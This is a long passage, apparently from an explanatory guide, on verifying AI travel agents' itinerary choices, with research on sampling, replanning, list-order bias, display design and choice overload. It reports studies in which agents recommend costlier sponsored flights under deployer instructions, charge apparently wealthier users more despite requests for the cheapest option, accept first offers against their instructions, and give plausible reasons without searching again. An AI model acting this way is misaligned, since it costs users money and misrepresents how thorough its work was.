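With *q* = 10% and *n* = 30, the probability of drawing no better option is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. So if none of 30 randomly drawn options is better, the travellers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of all options are better. In a set of 10,000, hundreds of trips could still be better. Lowering the limit to ten better trips in 10,000 would take about 3,000 draws, which is too many to check without software.

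The draws have to be random, which rules out using the first page of search results or a set of alternatives picked by the agent, since it may have picked weak ones to make its proposal look good. A trip that is £1 cheaper also counts the same in the sample as one that is £400 cheaper. The lower bound makes up for this because it limits how large any saving can be.

Asking the agent the same question again is a cruder version of this test. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that repeated requests can return different products. If the second answer beats the first on the traveller's objective, the first was not optimal. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the plan is optimal, because the agent may have made the same mistake twice.

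### Asking "why not this one?"

Travellers often have a particular alternative in mind, such as a hotel that a friend recommended. Questions about such alternatives have the form "Why A rather than B?" Researchers in automated planning, the study of software that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, call these contrastive questions.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action at all. Krarup and colleagues then built a system that answers such questions by planning again:

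1. The user asks why the plan doesn't include the river hotel.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint: the trip must use that hotel.
3. The planner solves the problem again with the constraint added.
4. The user sees the old and new plans side by side, with their costs and differences.

Adding a requirement can never improve the best possible result, because every trip that meets the longer list of requirements also meets the shorter one. So if the new plan costs £1,690, the £1,720 plan was not the cheapest. If it costs £1,760, the river hotel would probably not have saved money, but a trip using another hotel still might. The conclusion about the river hotel also depends on the planner having found the best trip that uses it.

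Planning again need not take long. On standard test problems, such as scheduling elevators and the crew of a space station, the median delay was under four seconds, though one question added almost two minutes. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes how users can add one question to another. A traveller could ask for the river hotel, then for an earlier flight as well. The main limit is that people can only ask about alternatives they can think of. An agent built on a language model may also give a plausible reason without searching again, so the traveller should ask for the alternative plan and its price.

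### Why nobody can compare every itinerary

Optimising a whole itinerary is much harder than choosing a flight. Its core is the orienteering problem, named after the sport. Each place has a score, and each visit and journey takes a known time. The task is to choose which places to visit, and in what order, so as to

maximise the total score of the places visited, subject to total visiting and travel time ≤ the time available.

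Choosing the highest-scoring place first doesn't always produce the best trip. Suppose the Lisbon travellers have four hours left. A palace scores 10 points and takes all four hours, including travel, while a museum and a viewpoint each score 6 points and take two hours. Choosing the palace gives 10 points, but visiting the museum and the viewpoint gives 12.

Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. There are about 428 million ways to choose six sights from 30 and put them in order. With 20 pairs of flights and 50 hotels to choose from, there are about 428 billion possible trips. The orienteering problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time growing extremely fast as places are added.

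A weekend in one city may still be a small enough problem to solve exactly. Many solvers track the best route found so far and an upper limit on any route's score. When that route's score reaches the limit, the route is optimal for the scores and travel times in the program. If the solver stops early, the gap between the score and the limit is the most by which another route could be better. An agent could report that gap, which would be more informative than just calling the route "best".

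### List order and sellers' wording

Without such a proof, it helps to know what tends to make an agent's choice depart from the traveller's objective. One influence is the order of the options. Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. All five were small models that a leading travel agent is unlikely to use, but order also affects stronger models.

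In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to choose among five invented hotels, using 3,024 sets of hotels per model. The hotels were listed in random order, so any advantage from being listed first had nothing to do with the hotel itself. That advantage was worth about $12 a night on average, though one model's preference for the first hotel was roughly ten times stronger than average. The models did not mention position when they gave reasons for their choices.

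In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. A better approach is to give the agent the same options in reverse order. If its choice changes, the order probably influenced it, although models' choices also vary somewhat between runs.

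Sellers can also influence agents through wording. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added a sentence to one of two otherwise matching products and raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, six of the sentences and framings each led agents to choose the favoured product at least 95% of the time, but the price increases needed to cancel out their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On an £800 hotel bill, those increases would be about £13 and £171.

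Some of that premium may be reasonable, because a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product is useful if it is true. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" produced one of the largest premiums, even though it means the same as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

### Sponsorship and guesses about wealth

The company that runs an agent may have its own reasons to prefer one seller. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models instructions that gently favoured sponsors, and most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with twelve models and 100 trials each. The models had to choose between a sponsored flight to Mumbai for $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Maier and colleagues also tested short additions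 to the user's request:

| Addition to the request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from stating an objective, although the paper's title credits the table. Maier and colleagues did not test a table on its own. A table also can't include flights that the agent never found, and this experiment had only two flights.

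In the mock shop, a visible "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, lowering a 10% chance to between 8% and 9%. Models seem to give less weight to a product when the shop labels it as an advertisement, but they often follow private instructions from the company that deploys them.

A platform can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks about a feature where the sponsor's product does well. That product can still be recommended when the user answers truthfully and the program making the final recommendation has no information about the sponsor. A travel agent might ask about breakfast but never about the distance to the metro. The test used synthetic data, so it shows that this can happen, not that companies do it.

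Advertising in these products is growing. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. Advertising gives the company a commercial interest in what people buy, although an advertisement next to an answer doesn't prove that it changed the answer.

An agent with access to someone's email may also guess how much they can afford. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models the same 200 flights between Denver and Chicago and information about 32 invented users. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users across the kinds of purchase tested. That might suit users who expressed no preference about price, but it is harder to defend when they ask for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and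 $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Incomplete searches and first offers

Agents also miss options because they stop looking early. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents bought meals for 100 customers from 300 restaurants, and a similar market for building contractors. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

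When AI agents' searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit, meaning the value of what they got minus the price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Asking an agent to "search everything" may therefore not help unless it can also compare what it finds.

The agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. They had been told to find the lowest price that met the customer's needs, so agents that took the first adequate offer did not follow their instructions. The effect may be weaker for flights, since one query can return many fares at once. It could matter more for tours or private rentals, where an agent has to wait for each seller to reply.

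### Whether travellers need the best trip

A good objection to all this checking is that most people only need a trip that is good enough. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they decide what would satisfy them and take the first option that does. Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Further searching could save the Lisbon travellers at most £120, or £40 each, and an evening's work might save nothing.

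Travellers who satisfice do not need to prove that no better trip exists, but they still have to verify that the plan meets their standards, which is mostly a feasibility check. They also have to check that the standards are their own, since an agent that fills in "three stars or above" has decided for them what counts as good enough.

The standards should also be realistic. Simon expected people to raise their standards when good options were easy to find and lower them when they weren't. A traveller who sees only one plan can't do this. If similar trips usually cost £1,100, for example, a limit of £1,800 was too generous. A random sample of possible trips is a good way to find this out. If a plan beats all 30 trips drawn at random from 10,000, that is good evidence that it is in the top tenth, though poor evidence that it is the best.

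Satisficing is riskier when somebody else controls the search. People who search for themselves may find a bargain before they find a trip that barely meets their standards. An agent that favours a sponsor can look for the most profitable trip that still meets them, so a traveller who states a budget of £1,800 may be charged £1,799. In the Mumbai experiment, a traveller who had asked for any flight under $1,500 would have had no grounds to reject the sponsored one, even though the alternative cost about half as much. Travellers who want only a good enough trip should therefore still look for a dominating option and work out a rough lower bound on the price. If the plan costs £120 more than that bound, they can reasonably stop, but a gap of £620 is worth another search.

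## Displays that let people see many options at once

People can spot a dominating option among five fares, but not by reading through 10,000. An agent that has collected those fares can present them in a form people can take in, rather than showing only its choice, so that travellers can compare the recommended trip with the alternatives. The display will still omit any trips the agent didn't find.

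### From thousands of options to one

Suppose an agent has found 2,400 combinations of flights and hotels for the Lisbon trip. A display can reduce them to one choice in four steps:

1. Filter out every option that breaks a hard constraint, such as the £1,800 budget. Say 900 remain.
2. Remove the dominated options, which might leave 30 on the trade-off frontier.
3. Plot those 30 so that the travellers can see what they would gain and lose by switching from one to another.
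4. Show details, such as baggage rules and the hotel's address, only when someone selects an option.

The agent has to filter out trips that fail the travellers' requirements before it removes dominated options. Suppose the travellers insist on a hotel with a lift. A £1,500 trip without a lift might be both cheaper and quicker than a £1,560 trip with one. If the agent removes dominated options first, it discards the £1,560 trip. The filter then removes the £1,500 trip too, so the travellers never see the trip that met their requirement.

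Removing dominated options can also go wrong when the filter works. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2018) points out that removing these options assumes the system knows all of the user's criteria. Nobody told the Lisbon agent about the 1 km walking limit, so it might drop a hotel beside a metro station because another hotel is £10 cheaper and has better reviews. Fading dominated options would be safer than deleting them. The display should also show how many options remain after each step. If only 12 of 2,400 remained, the travellers would have reason to suspect that a rule was too strict.

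### Why extra criteria make the choice harder

The frontier grows quickly as people add criteria. Let *M*(*n*, *d*) be the expected number of options on the frontier when someone compares *n* options on *d* criteria. If the criteria are independent of one another and no two options tie, then

*M*(*n*, *d*) = *M*(1, *d* − 1)/1 + *M*(2, *d* − 1)/2 + … + *M*(*n*, *d* − 1)/*n*, with *M*(*n*, 1) = 1.

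With a single criterion there is one best option, so *M*(*n*, 1) = 1. With two criteria, price and journey time, if the fares are sorted from cheapest to most expensive, the tenth is on the frontier only if it is faster than all nine cheaper ones. When price and time are independent, each of the ten is equally likely to be the fastest, so the chance is 1/10. Adding these chances for all *n* fares gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

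With a third criterion, the tenth fare has to be on the frontier of the first ten fares for the other two criteria. That frontier has *M*(10, 2) members on average, so the chance is *M*(10, 2)/10. Each further criterion repeats the same step. For 10,000 options, the results are:

| Number of criteria | Expected options on the frontier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 4 | 165 |
| 5 | 426 |
| 6 | 903 |

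Anyone can look through ten fares, but few people would compare 165 on four criteria at once.

Real criteria are rarely independent. Flights with fewer stops also tend to be shorter, so adding the number of stops to a comparison of journey times may add few options to the frontier. Comparing hotels on both price and quality leaves many options there, because better hotels usually cost more and neither the cheap ones nor the good ones dominate. In the extreme case where every faster flight costs more, all 10,000 fares are on the frontier.

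Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues (2013) say in *A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems* that large frontiers put a heavy mental burden on the person choosing. They suggest an interactive search in which users state the levels they hope to reach and work towards a preferred option in stages. Travellers can get a similar result by turning one criterion into a hard constraint. If half of the 10,000 fares depart after 9:00, and travellers compare only those fares on the other three criteria, the expected frontier shrinks from 165 options to about 42. But they will never see a much cheaper flight that leaves at 8:55.

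People may also ignore extra criteria. Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, varied the number of options and criteria on a chart. Their results suggest a limit to how many criteria participants considered. A display with eight columns may therefore look thorough while people choose using only three or four.

### Tables and scatterplots

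The most familiar display is a sortable table, with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. It is good for checking exact claims. To check that an agent chose the cheapest direct flight, the traveller can filter for direct flights, sort by price and look at the top row. Sorting by price also exposes dominated fares, since any fare that takes longer than one above it is slower and no cheaper.

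Tables show the overall pattern less well, because a screen may hold only 15 or 20 rows and the reader has to remember the rest. Some research tools address this by drawing numbers as bars. *EventColumn* (2026) describes two of them, LineUp and Taggle. LineUp puts bars inside the table's columns and lets users sort and weight the columns. Taggle, an extension of LineUp, can shrink each row to one pixel high so that hundreds of options fit on a screen, but users can't read exact prices from rows that thin.

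A scatterplot shows at a glance how options compare, but usually on only two criteria. In a plot of the five fares from the previous section, with price on the horizontal axis and journey time on the vertical axis, the ideal fare would be in the bottom left corner. A (£120, 7 h) is at the top left, B (£150, 4 h) is lower and slightly to the right, and D (£210, 2 h 45 min) is lower still and further right. A fare dominates any other that is above and to the right of it, so B dominates C (£165, 5 h) and D dominates E (£220, 3 h 30 min).

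The slope of a line between two fares shows how much time each extra pound saves. It is steep from A to B and much flatter from B to D.

The plot works just as well with 10,000 fares. The frontier is the lower left edge of the cloud of dots, so a traveller only has to check whether the recommended fare is on that edge. If it is well inside the cloud, some other fare is both cheaper and faster. But the plot leaves out anything that isn't on an axis, such as a £30 charge for a suitcase or an arrival at 2:00. Dots for similar fares may also cover one another.

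### Parallel coordinates

Designers can use parallel coordinates to show options with more than two criteria. This chart has parallel vertical axes, one for each criterion, and each option is a line that crosses every axis at the option's value. If the best value is at the top of each axis, one option dominates another when its line is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. Where two lines cross between axes, each option is better on one of the two neighbouring criteria. A traveller can select the top part of an axis, for instance hotels rated above 8, and see what those hotels cost.

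The chart can show whether a recommended hotel is good on every criterion or excellent on one and poor on the rest. With several hundred options the lines become tangled, and trade-offs between distant axes are hard to see.

*Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged the distances between three points. Scatterplots worked well for two dimensions, but participants did significantly better with parallel coordinates as the number of dimensions rose to eight. Eye tracking also showed that people looked more at the left side of scatterplots and the centre of parallel coordinates. If travellers do the same when comparing fares, they may pay less attention to fast, expensive flights on the right of a scatterplot. However, choosing a holiday is more complex than judging distances, so these results may not apply.

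Researchers disagree about whether parallel coordinates are too difficult for ordinary users. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) notes that critics often consider the chart difficult for first-time users. But in *An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection*, Kiesling, Gettinger and colleagues found that people who used parallel coordinates thought their method was easier to use than people who used heat maps (tables with cells coloured by value) thought theirs was. Other evidence is limited. In *Evaluation of Parallel Coordinates*, Johansson and Forsell found surprisingly few user studies, given how much research there is on the technique.

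### Weighted bars

Tools such as ValueCharts and LineUp combine several criteria into one score. The user sets how much each criterion matters, for example by widening its column. The tool then stacks each option's weighted scores into a single bar and sorts the bars by length.

To do this it has to convert pounds and hours to the same scale. A common method gives the best value a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0:

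score = (worst value − this value) ÷ (worst value − best value).

For the five fares, with price and time weighted equally, this gives:

| Fare | Price score | Time score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Option B ranks first and stays there as long as price has between 33% and 70% of the weight, so a traveller who is unsure about the exact weights can still be fairly sure about the choice. Weighted bars are most useful for checking whether a ranking holds when the weights change. If a small change puts another option on top, the agent's choice depended on a preference that the traveller may never have stated.

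The bars don't show what the weights mean in money. Here, equal weights make an hour worth about £23.50, but that figure depends on the range of the options. If the agent adds a sixth fare that nobody would buy, costing £520 and taking five hours, the price scores cover a range of £400 instead of £100. Equal weights then make an hour worth about £94, and D overtakes B as the recommendation. A display can prevent this by having users state directly how much an hour is worth to them.

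Weighted scores can also miss good options. A fare of £185 taking 3 h 40 min would be on the frontier, because it is faster than B and cheaper than D, but B or D would score higher whatever weights the traveller chose. It might still be the right fare for someone who cannot spend more than £200. That traveller would find it only by filtering out fares above the limit.

### Timelines, calendars and maps

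A flight timeline draws each journey as a bar across the hours of the day, with gaps or a different colour for stopovers. It shows whether fare A's seven hours include a long wait at an airport, and whether a connection is too tight. Travellers can also compare the arrival time with the hotel's check-in time. Local times can mislead when a flight crosses time zones, since a three-hour flight may appear to take two. London and Lisbon keep the same time, so this trip avoids the problem. Prices are hard to compare because each is usually only a number at the end of its bar.

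A price calendar shows the lowest fare for each date, so travellers can compare dates even if the agent treated theirs as fixed. If leaving on Tuesday instead of Friday cuts the fare from £200 to £170, the three Lisbon travellers save £90. However, the hotel might cost more that week, and the lowest fare may be for a 6:00 flight or exclude luggage. The calendar may also show a fare with only one seat left, which would not be available to all three travellers.

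A map is the easiest way to check distances. One of the Lisbon travellers could draw a circle with a 1 km radius around the hotel and see which sights and metro stations fall inside it. But the circle measures straight-line distance, so a station 800 m away may be a 1.1 km walk. Flat maps also give little idea of hills, which matter in Lisbon. The distance along the walking route is a better test, if the agent shows it.

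### Whether the type of display improves the choice

It is hard to measure whether someone has chosen the right holiday because people want different things. In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018) therefore asked participants how much each attribute of a holiday package mattered to them, then measured how well each person's choice of package agreed with those answers. This tests whether people follow their stated preferences, but not whether they would enjoy the trip.

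Participants used parallel coordinates, a table or a scatterplot matrix (a grid of small scatterplots covering every pair of criteria). The three displays were comparable on most measures, but the table had a slight advantage, mainly because people decided faster with it.

Dy and colleagues compared scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts, whose axes spread out like spokes. They scored accuracy by how good the chosen option was compared with the others available. No chart had a strong advantage in accuracy, but heat maps were faster to use. People who often used charts did better, perhaps because practice helps or because people who are good with charts use them more.

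Tables have their clearest advantage when people need to look up a value. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* describes a comparison of tables with scatterplots, bar charts, line charts and pie charts on small datasets, in which tables were the most accurate, fastest and most popular for this task. Checking a price or a departure time mostly means looking up a value, so a table is a sensible default, with a scatterplot for checking whether the agent picked a dominated fare.

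All these experiments compare one display of many options with another, so they don't show whether a traveller with a good chart would choose better than one who accepted the agent's recommendation.

### How bad options affect the choice

A dominated option may influence even people who would never buy it. In the attraction effect, an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Among the five fares, C could do this for B, because C is worse than B in every way but still cheaper than D. E could do the same for D. An agent designed to sell D could therefore show more fares like E alongside it, without hiding or misstating anything.

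Dimara, Bailly and colleagues tested two ways of reducing this effect. Participants made 20 choices between lottery tickets on a scatterplot that showed each ticket's prize and its chance of winning. Two tickets were on the frontier, one with a better chance and one with a bigger prize, and the rest were dominated. Extra dominated tickets were close to the ticket with the better chance in half the choices, and close to the one with the bigger prize in the other half. The bias is the difference, in percentage points, between how often people preferred the ticket with the better chance in the two halves. It should be zero for someone who ignores dominated tickets.

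One experiment, with 207 people, outlined the two frontier tickets in orange. The other, with 203 people, made participants delete tickets until only their choice was left.

| Display | Bias (95% interval) | Pairs of choices that included a dominated ticket | Average time for 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plot | 11 (6 to 16) | 2.4% | 8 min 41 s |
| Frontier outlined | 5 (0.7 to 11) | 5.3% | 2 min 14 s |
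| Ordinary plot, other experiment | 8 (4 to 12) | 3.3% | 6 min 28 s |
| Deleting unwanted tickets | 1.3 (−1.3 to 4) | 1.4% | 14 min 7 s |

The outline may have helped, but the interval for the difference runs from −1 to 12 points, which includes zero. People with the outline also finished much faster and picked more dominated tickets, even though the display marked the two good ones. They may have paid less attention because the display seemed to have done the work for them.

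Deleting tickets reduced the bias by about 7 points (interval 2 to 11), but took more than twice as long. In 30% of trials, though, participants deleted one of the two good tickets early on, so some may have decided first and then cleared the plot mechanically.

Deletion lets travellers remove an option for reasons that are not in the data. Someone can delete a hotel because they dislike its photos, whereas a filter can only use recorded attributes, such as a price above £150 a night. Dimara and colleagues note that LineUp, for example, allowed filtering but not the removal of single rows. Deleting options by hand is realistic for a frontier of 30 trips but not for all 900 that meet the constraints.

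### One result or several

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of showing alternatives, an experiment on how people react when an AI agent shows the results of several possible approaches instead of one. The experiment used data analysis rather than travel, but the question also arises in travel because an agent's choice can be valid for the task without suiting the user.

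The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each worked on two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question there were nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants gave their best guess at the answer and a range of plausible values.
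2. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or the highest result.
3. For the other they saw several analyses side by side. Half the participants saw all nine, and the other half saw only the lowest, the middle and the highest result.
4. After each question, they gave a new best guess and range, and rated the mental effort involved.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured overreliance by how far people moved towards an extreme result:

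weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (result shown − first guess).

A person whose first guess was 10, who saw a result of 30 and who changed the guess to 25 would have a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means accepting it completely. These were the changes when people saw several analyses instead of one:

| Measure | Change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
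| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 s | +103 to +173 s |
| Mental load from the task's complexity (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Mental load from the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Useful effort spent on learning (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

The standardised effect on the weight was −0.63, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues class as very large. People's final guesses were also closer to the middle of the nine results. But seeing defensible analyses contradict one another didn't make people much less certain, as their ranges of plausible values barely widened.

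Nine analyses seemed to add little beyond three. The weight on extreme results fell by another 0.08, with a range from −0.25 to +0.10, and people spent about 26 seconds longer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. But they did not register this comparison in advance, it involved only 24 people on each side, and every range includes zero. The experiment therefore can't establish whether nine analyses are better than three, worse or about the same.

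The study's design probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The single analysis was always an extreme one, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the set of three always covered the full range of results. An agent that showed its top three hotels, all in one district and at similar prices, would reveal much less about the other options.

Travellers also have a different task, because they have to pick one trip, whereas an analyst can settle on a value between conflicting results. Still, only six of the 48 participants named a specific change to the analysis when asked what they would try next, and travellers who see one itinerary may be equally unlikely to think of other dates or districts. If so, two or three extra minutes with some contrasting trips would be little time compared with hours of planning.

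### Satisfaction and confidence

Many evaluations of AI planning tools measure only what users thought of them. *Beyond ChatBots* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes ExploreLLM, a tool the team built that splits a request such as "plan a trip to Tokyo" into smaller tasks and shows each as a card. Opening a card shows a recommendation and at least five options with checkboxes. Eight people planned a trip with ExploreLLM and with ChatGPT, spending up to five minutes with each tool.

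Five of the eight participants said they liked having options. One complained that the suggested times to visit were nearly identical, all between late August and early October. Lists therefore help more when the options differ in ways that matter to the traveller. The same participant also wanted to see the options on a map and switched to Google Maps partway through.

The options also have to be real. ExploreLLM generated its options with a 2023 language model and did not search for flights. One participant noticed that a suggested route ended at an airport that does not exist. Listing an invented flight neatly beside four real ones could make it more believable. In their study of ExploreLLM, Ma and colleagues did not measure how good the finished plans were or how many errors people missed.

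In ChoiceMates, several AI characters, such as a professional photographer and a hobbyist, each recommend a product and explain which criteria matter to them. The user can question them, ask them to debate and save useful criteria. In *ChoiceMates*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to choose climbing shoes, a fabric shaver and a robot vacuum cleaner. Each participant used a different method for each product: ChoiceMates, ordinary web search (which could include a chatbot) or a chatbot that coordinated its own team of agents.

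People were more confident and more satisfied with ChoiceMates than with web search, with average satisfaction of 5.6 out of 7 against 4.1. They rated the quality of their decision at 6.3 with ChoiceMates, 5.1 with web search and 4.7 with the other chatbot, but only the difference between ChoiceMates and the other chatbot was statistically significant. Nobody checked whether the products suited them. Park and colleagues also caution that the design may not suit decisions with several steps, such as trip planning.

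People's own ratings may not be a good measure of their confidence. In the holiday experiment, Dimara and colleagues found signs that indirect measures revealed differences between displays better than direct questions did. An indirect measure might be whether people stick to their choice when they can change it. A company that only asks users how sure they feel could miss differences between its displays.

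### Choice overload

A common objection to these displays is that more options make people unhappy or stop them from choosing at all. The best-known evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. Shoppers at a supermarket tasting stand saw either 24 jams or six. About 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the larger one. By this reasoning, users are better off with an agent that shows them a single trip.

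Later research found that the effect is far from universal. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was close to zero, but results varied widely, and in some experiments people did better with more options. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results covering about 7,200 participants to find out when overload occurs. It was more likely when:

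- the options were complex or hard to compare;
- the decision itself was difficult, for instance because of time pressure;
- people were unsure what they wanted;
- people wanted to choose with as little effort as possible.

Booking a trip can meet all four conditions, especially for someone who uses an agent to save effort. The objection is therefore stronger for travel than the average effect suggests, and an agent that showed users 900 valid trips at once would probably discourage some of them.

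The objection that many options cause choice overload is weaker against a well-designed display. Overload depends partly on how hard the options are to compare, and filtering, sorting and removing dominated options make comparison easier. Research on overload also looks mainly at whether people buy something and how they feel about it afterwards. A traveller might be happy with a single recommended trip because the display left out one that was £120 cheaper.

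An agent can also recommend one trip, show a few alternatives that differ from it in useful ways, and keep the rest of the frontier one click away. For Lisbon, the alternatives might be the cheapest valid trip, the one with the shortest journey and the one with the least walking. Two participants in the data-analysis experiment asked for something similar. They wanted the agent to mark its preferred analysis, and one explained that the alternatives would still be there in case of disagreement.

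## Checking that the plan suits the travellers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who ran the data-analysis experiment, distinguish task-valid results, which meet every condition in the request, from user-valid results, which also suit needs the user did not mention.

In one example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine, giving the ages in case children get a discount. The agent finds a price, and the teacher reviews its actions, confirms that the price matches the website and is within budget, and has the agent buy the tickets. At the aquarium, the school has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the pupils lived in the state.

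The teacher checked carefully, and the price was correct for the request as written. The website had different prices for residents, and the teacher knew things about the pupils that the agent didn't, but nobody connected the two. The Lisbon trip could fail in the same way. One traveller knows they cannot walk more than 1 km, and the agent may have a map showing that the hotel is 1.4 km from the nearest metro station. Neither fact looks like a problem on its own. A more capable agent could make the same mistake.

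An agent can uncover unstated needs by asking about them, inferring them from past choices or showing travellers a concrete plan to correct.

### Asking

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel agents, defines implicit preferences as those the user knows but the agent can learn only by asking. The walking limit fits this definition, and asking "Does anyone in your group find walking difficult?" would probably reveal it.

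Other preferences are harder to ask about, because people can't always put them into words. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. The travellers also tried planning a trip with Gemini and with Tripadvisor. One said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Another had a sense of the hotels she liked but couldn't turn it into keywords or filters, so she preferred to browse.

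Even an answer that seems clear can mean different things to the traveller and the planner. One traveller selected "nature" in Tripadvisor and found that none of the suggestions matched, perhaps because the site counted beaches as nature. Another entered "short trails" and got cycling routes. The professionals dealt with this by asking follow-up questions. One said she asks clients who like hiking whether they mean paved paths or dirt tracks through the mountains. They also questioned unrealistic requests, such as a four-day trip to the Maldives when the flights would take up much of that time.

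The AI tools tended to produce an itinerary straight away and respond only to what the travellers had said. The sessions took place in 2024 and lasted about half an hour per tool, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. People's difficulty in describing what they want is less likely to have changed.

### Inferring from past choices

Inferring preferences saves the traveller from answering questions, and the professionals did it too. One asked new clients about a memorable experience from an earlier trip, and when a couple described a meal in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. She had heard why they valued the trip, whereas software often has only a list of purchases.

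Such a list can mislead. *HabitusMem* (2026), which proposes a different kind of memory for agents, points out that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's taste, and that people move house and lose interest in things. Similarly, a run of hostel bookings may date from when the traveller was a student.

An agent can also remember a need but fail to act on it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. They asked about each preference directly, for instance whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In a separate test, they set a task where the preference should matter but wasn't mentioned, such as suggesting a place for a spring picnic.

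Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. Health-related needs were among those they used least. No system recalled more than 56% of the preferences that came up only in passing, for example in an email the user wanted polished. An agent with access to the Lisbon traveller's messages might therefore have read about the walking limit and still chosen the distant hotel. The models tested were older than the leading ones of December 2026, so these rates may have improved.

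The opposite mistake is to use a remembered preference where it doesn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) calls this over-personalisation. In one example, the memory records that a user likes a home full of people, and the user then asks for help with a moody cat. The irrelevant memory makes the model much more likely to bring up related ideas. Similarly, a travel agent with a record that a user enjoyed one wine tour could put a vineyard in every itinerary.

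When models have little information, they may rely on crude assumptions. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that, without special training, they often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Their recommendations improved when they were trained to imitate a statistical model that correctly updates its estimates. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) reports that the skill carried over to new subjects.

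A model may also guess users' preferences from who they appear to be. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that recommended venues differed systematically between demographic profiles. Some of those differences may reflect the groups' real average tastes, but an average is weak evidence of what a particular retired couple would like.

### Showing a plan to correct

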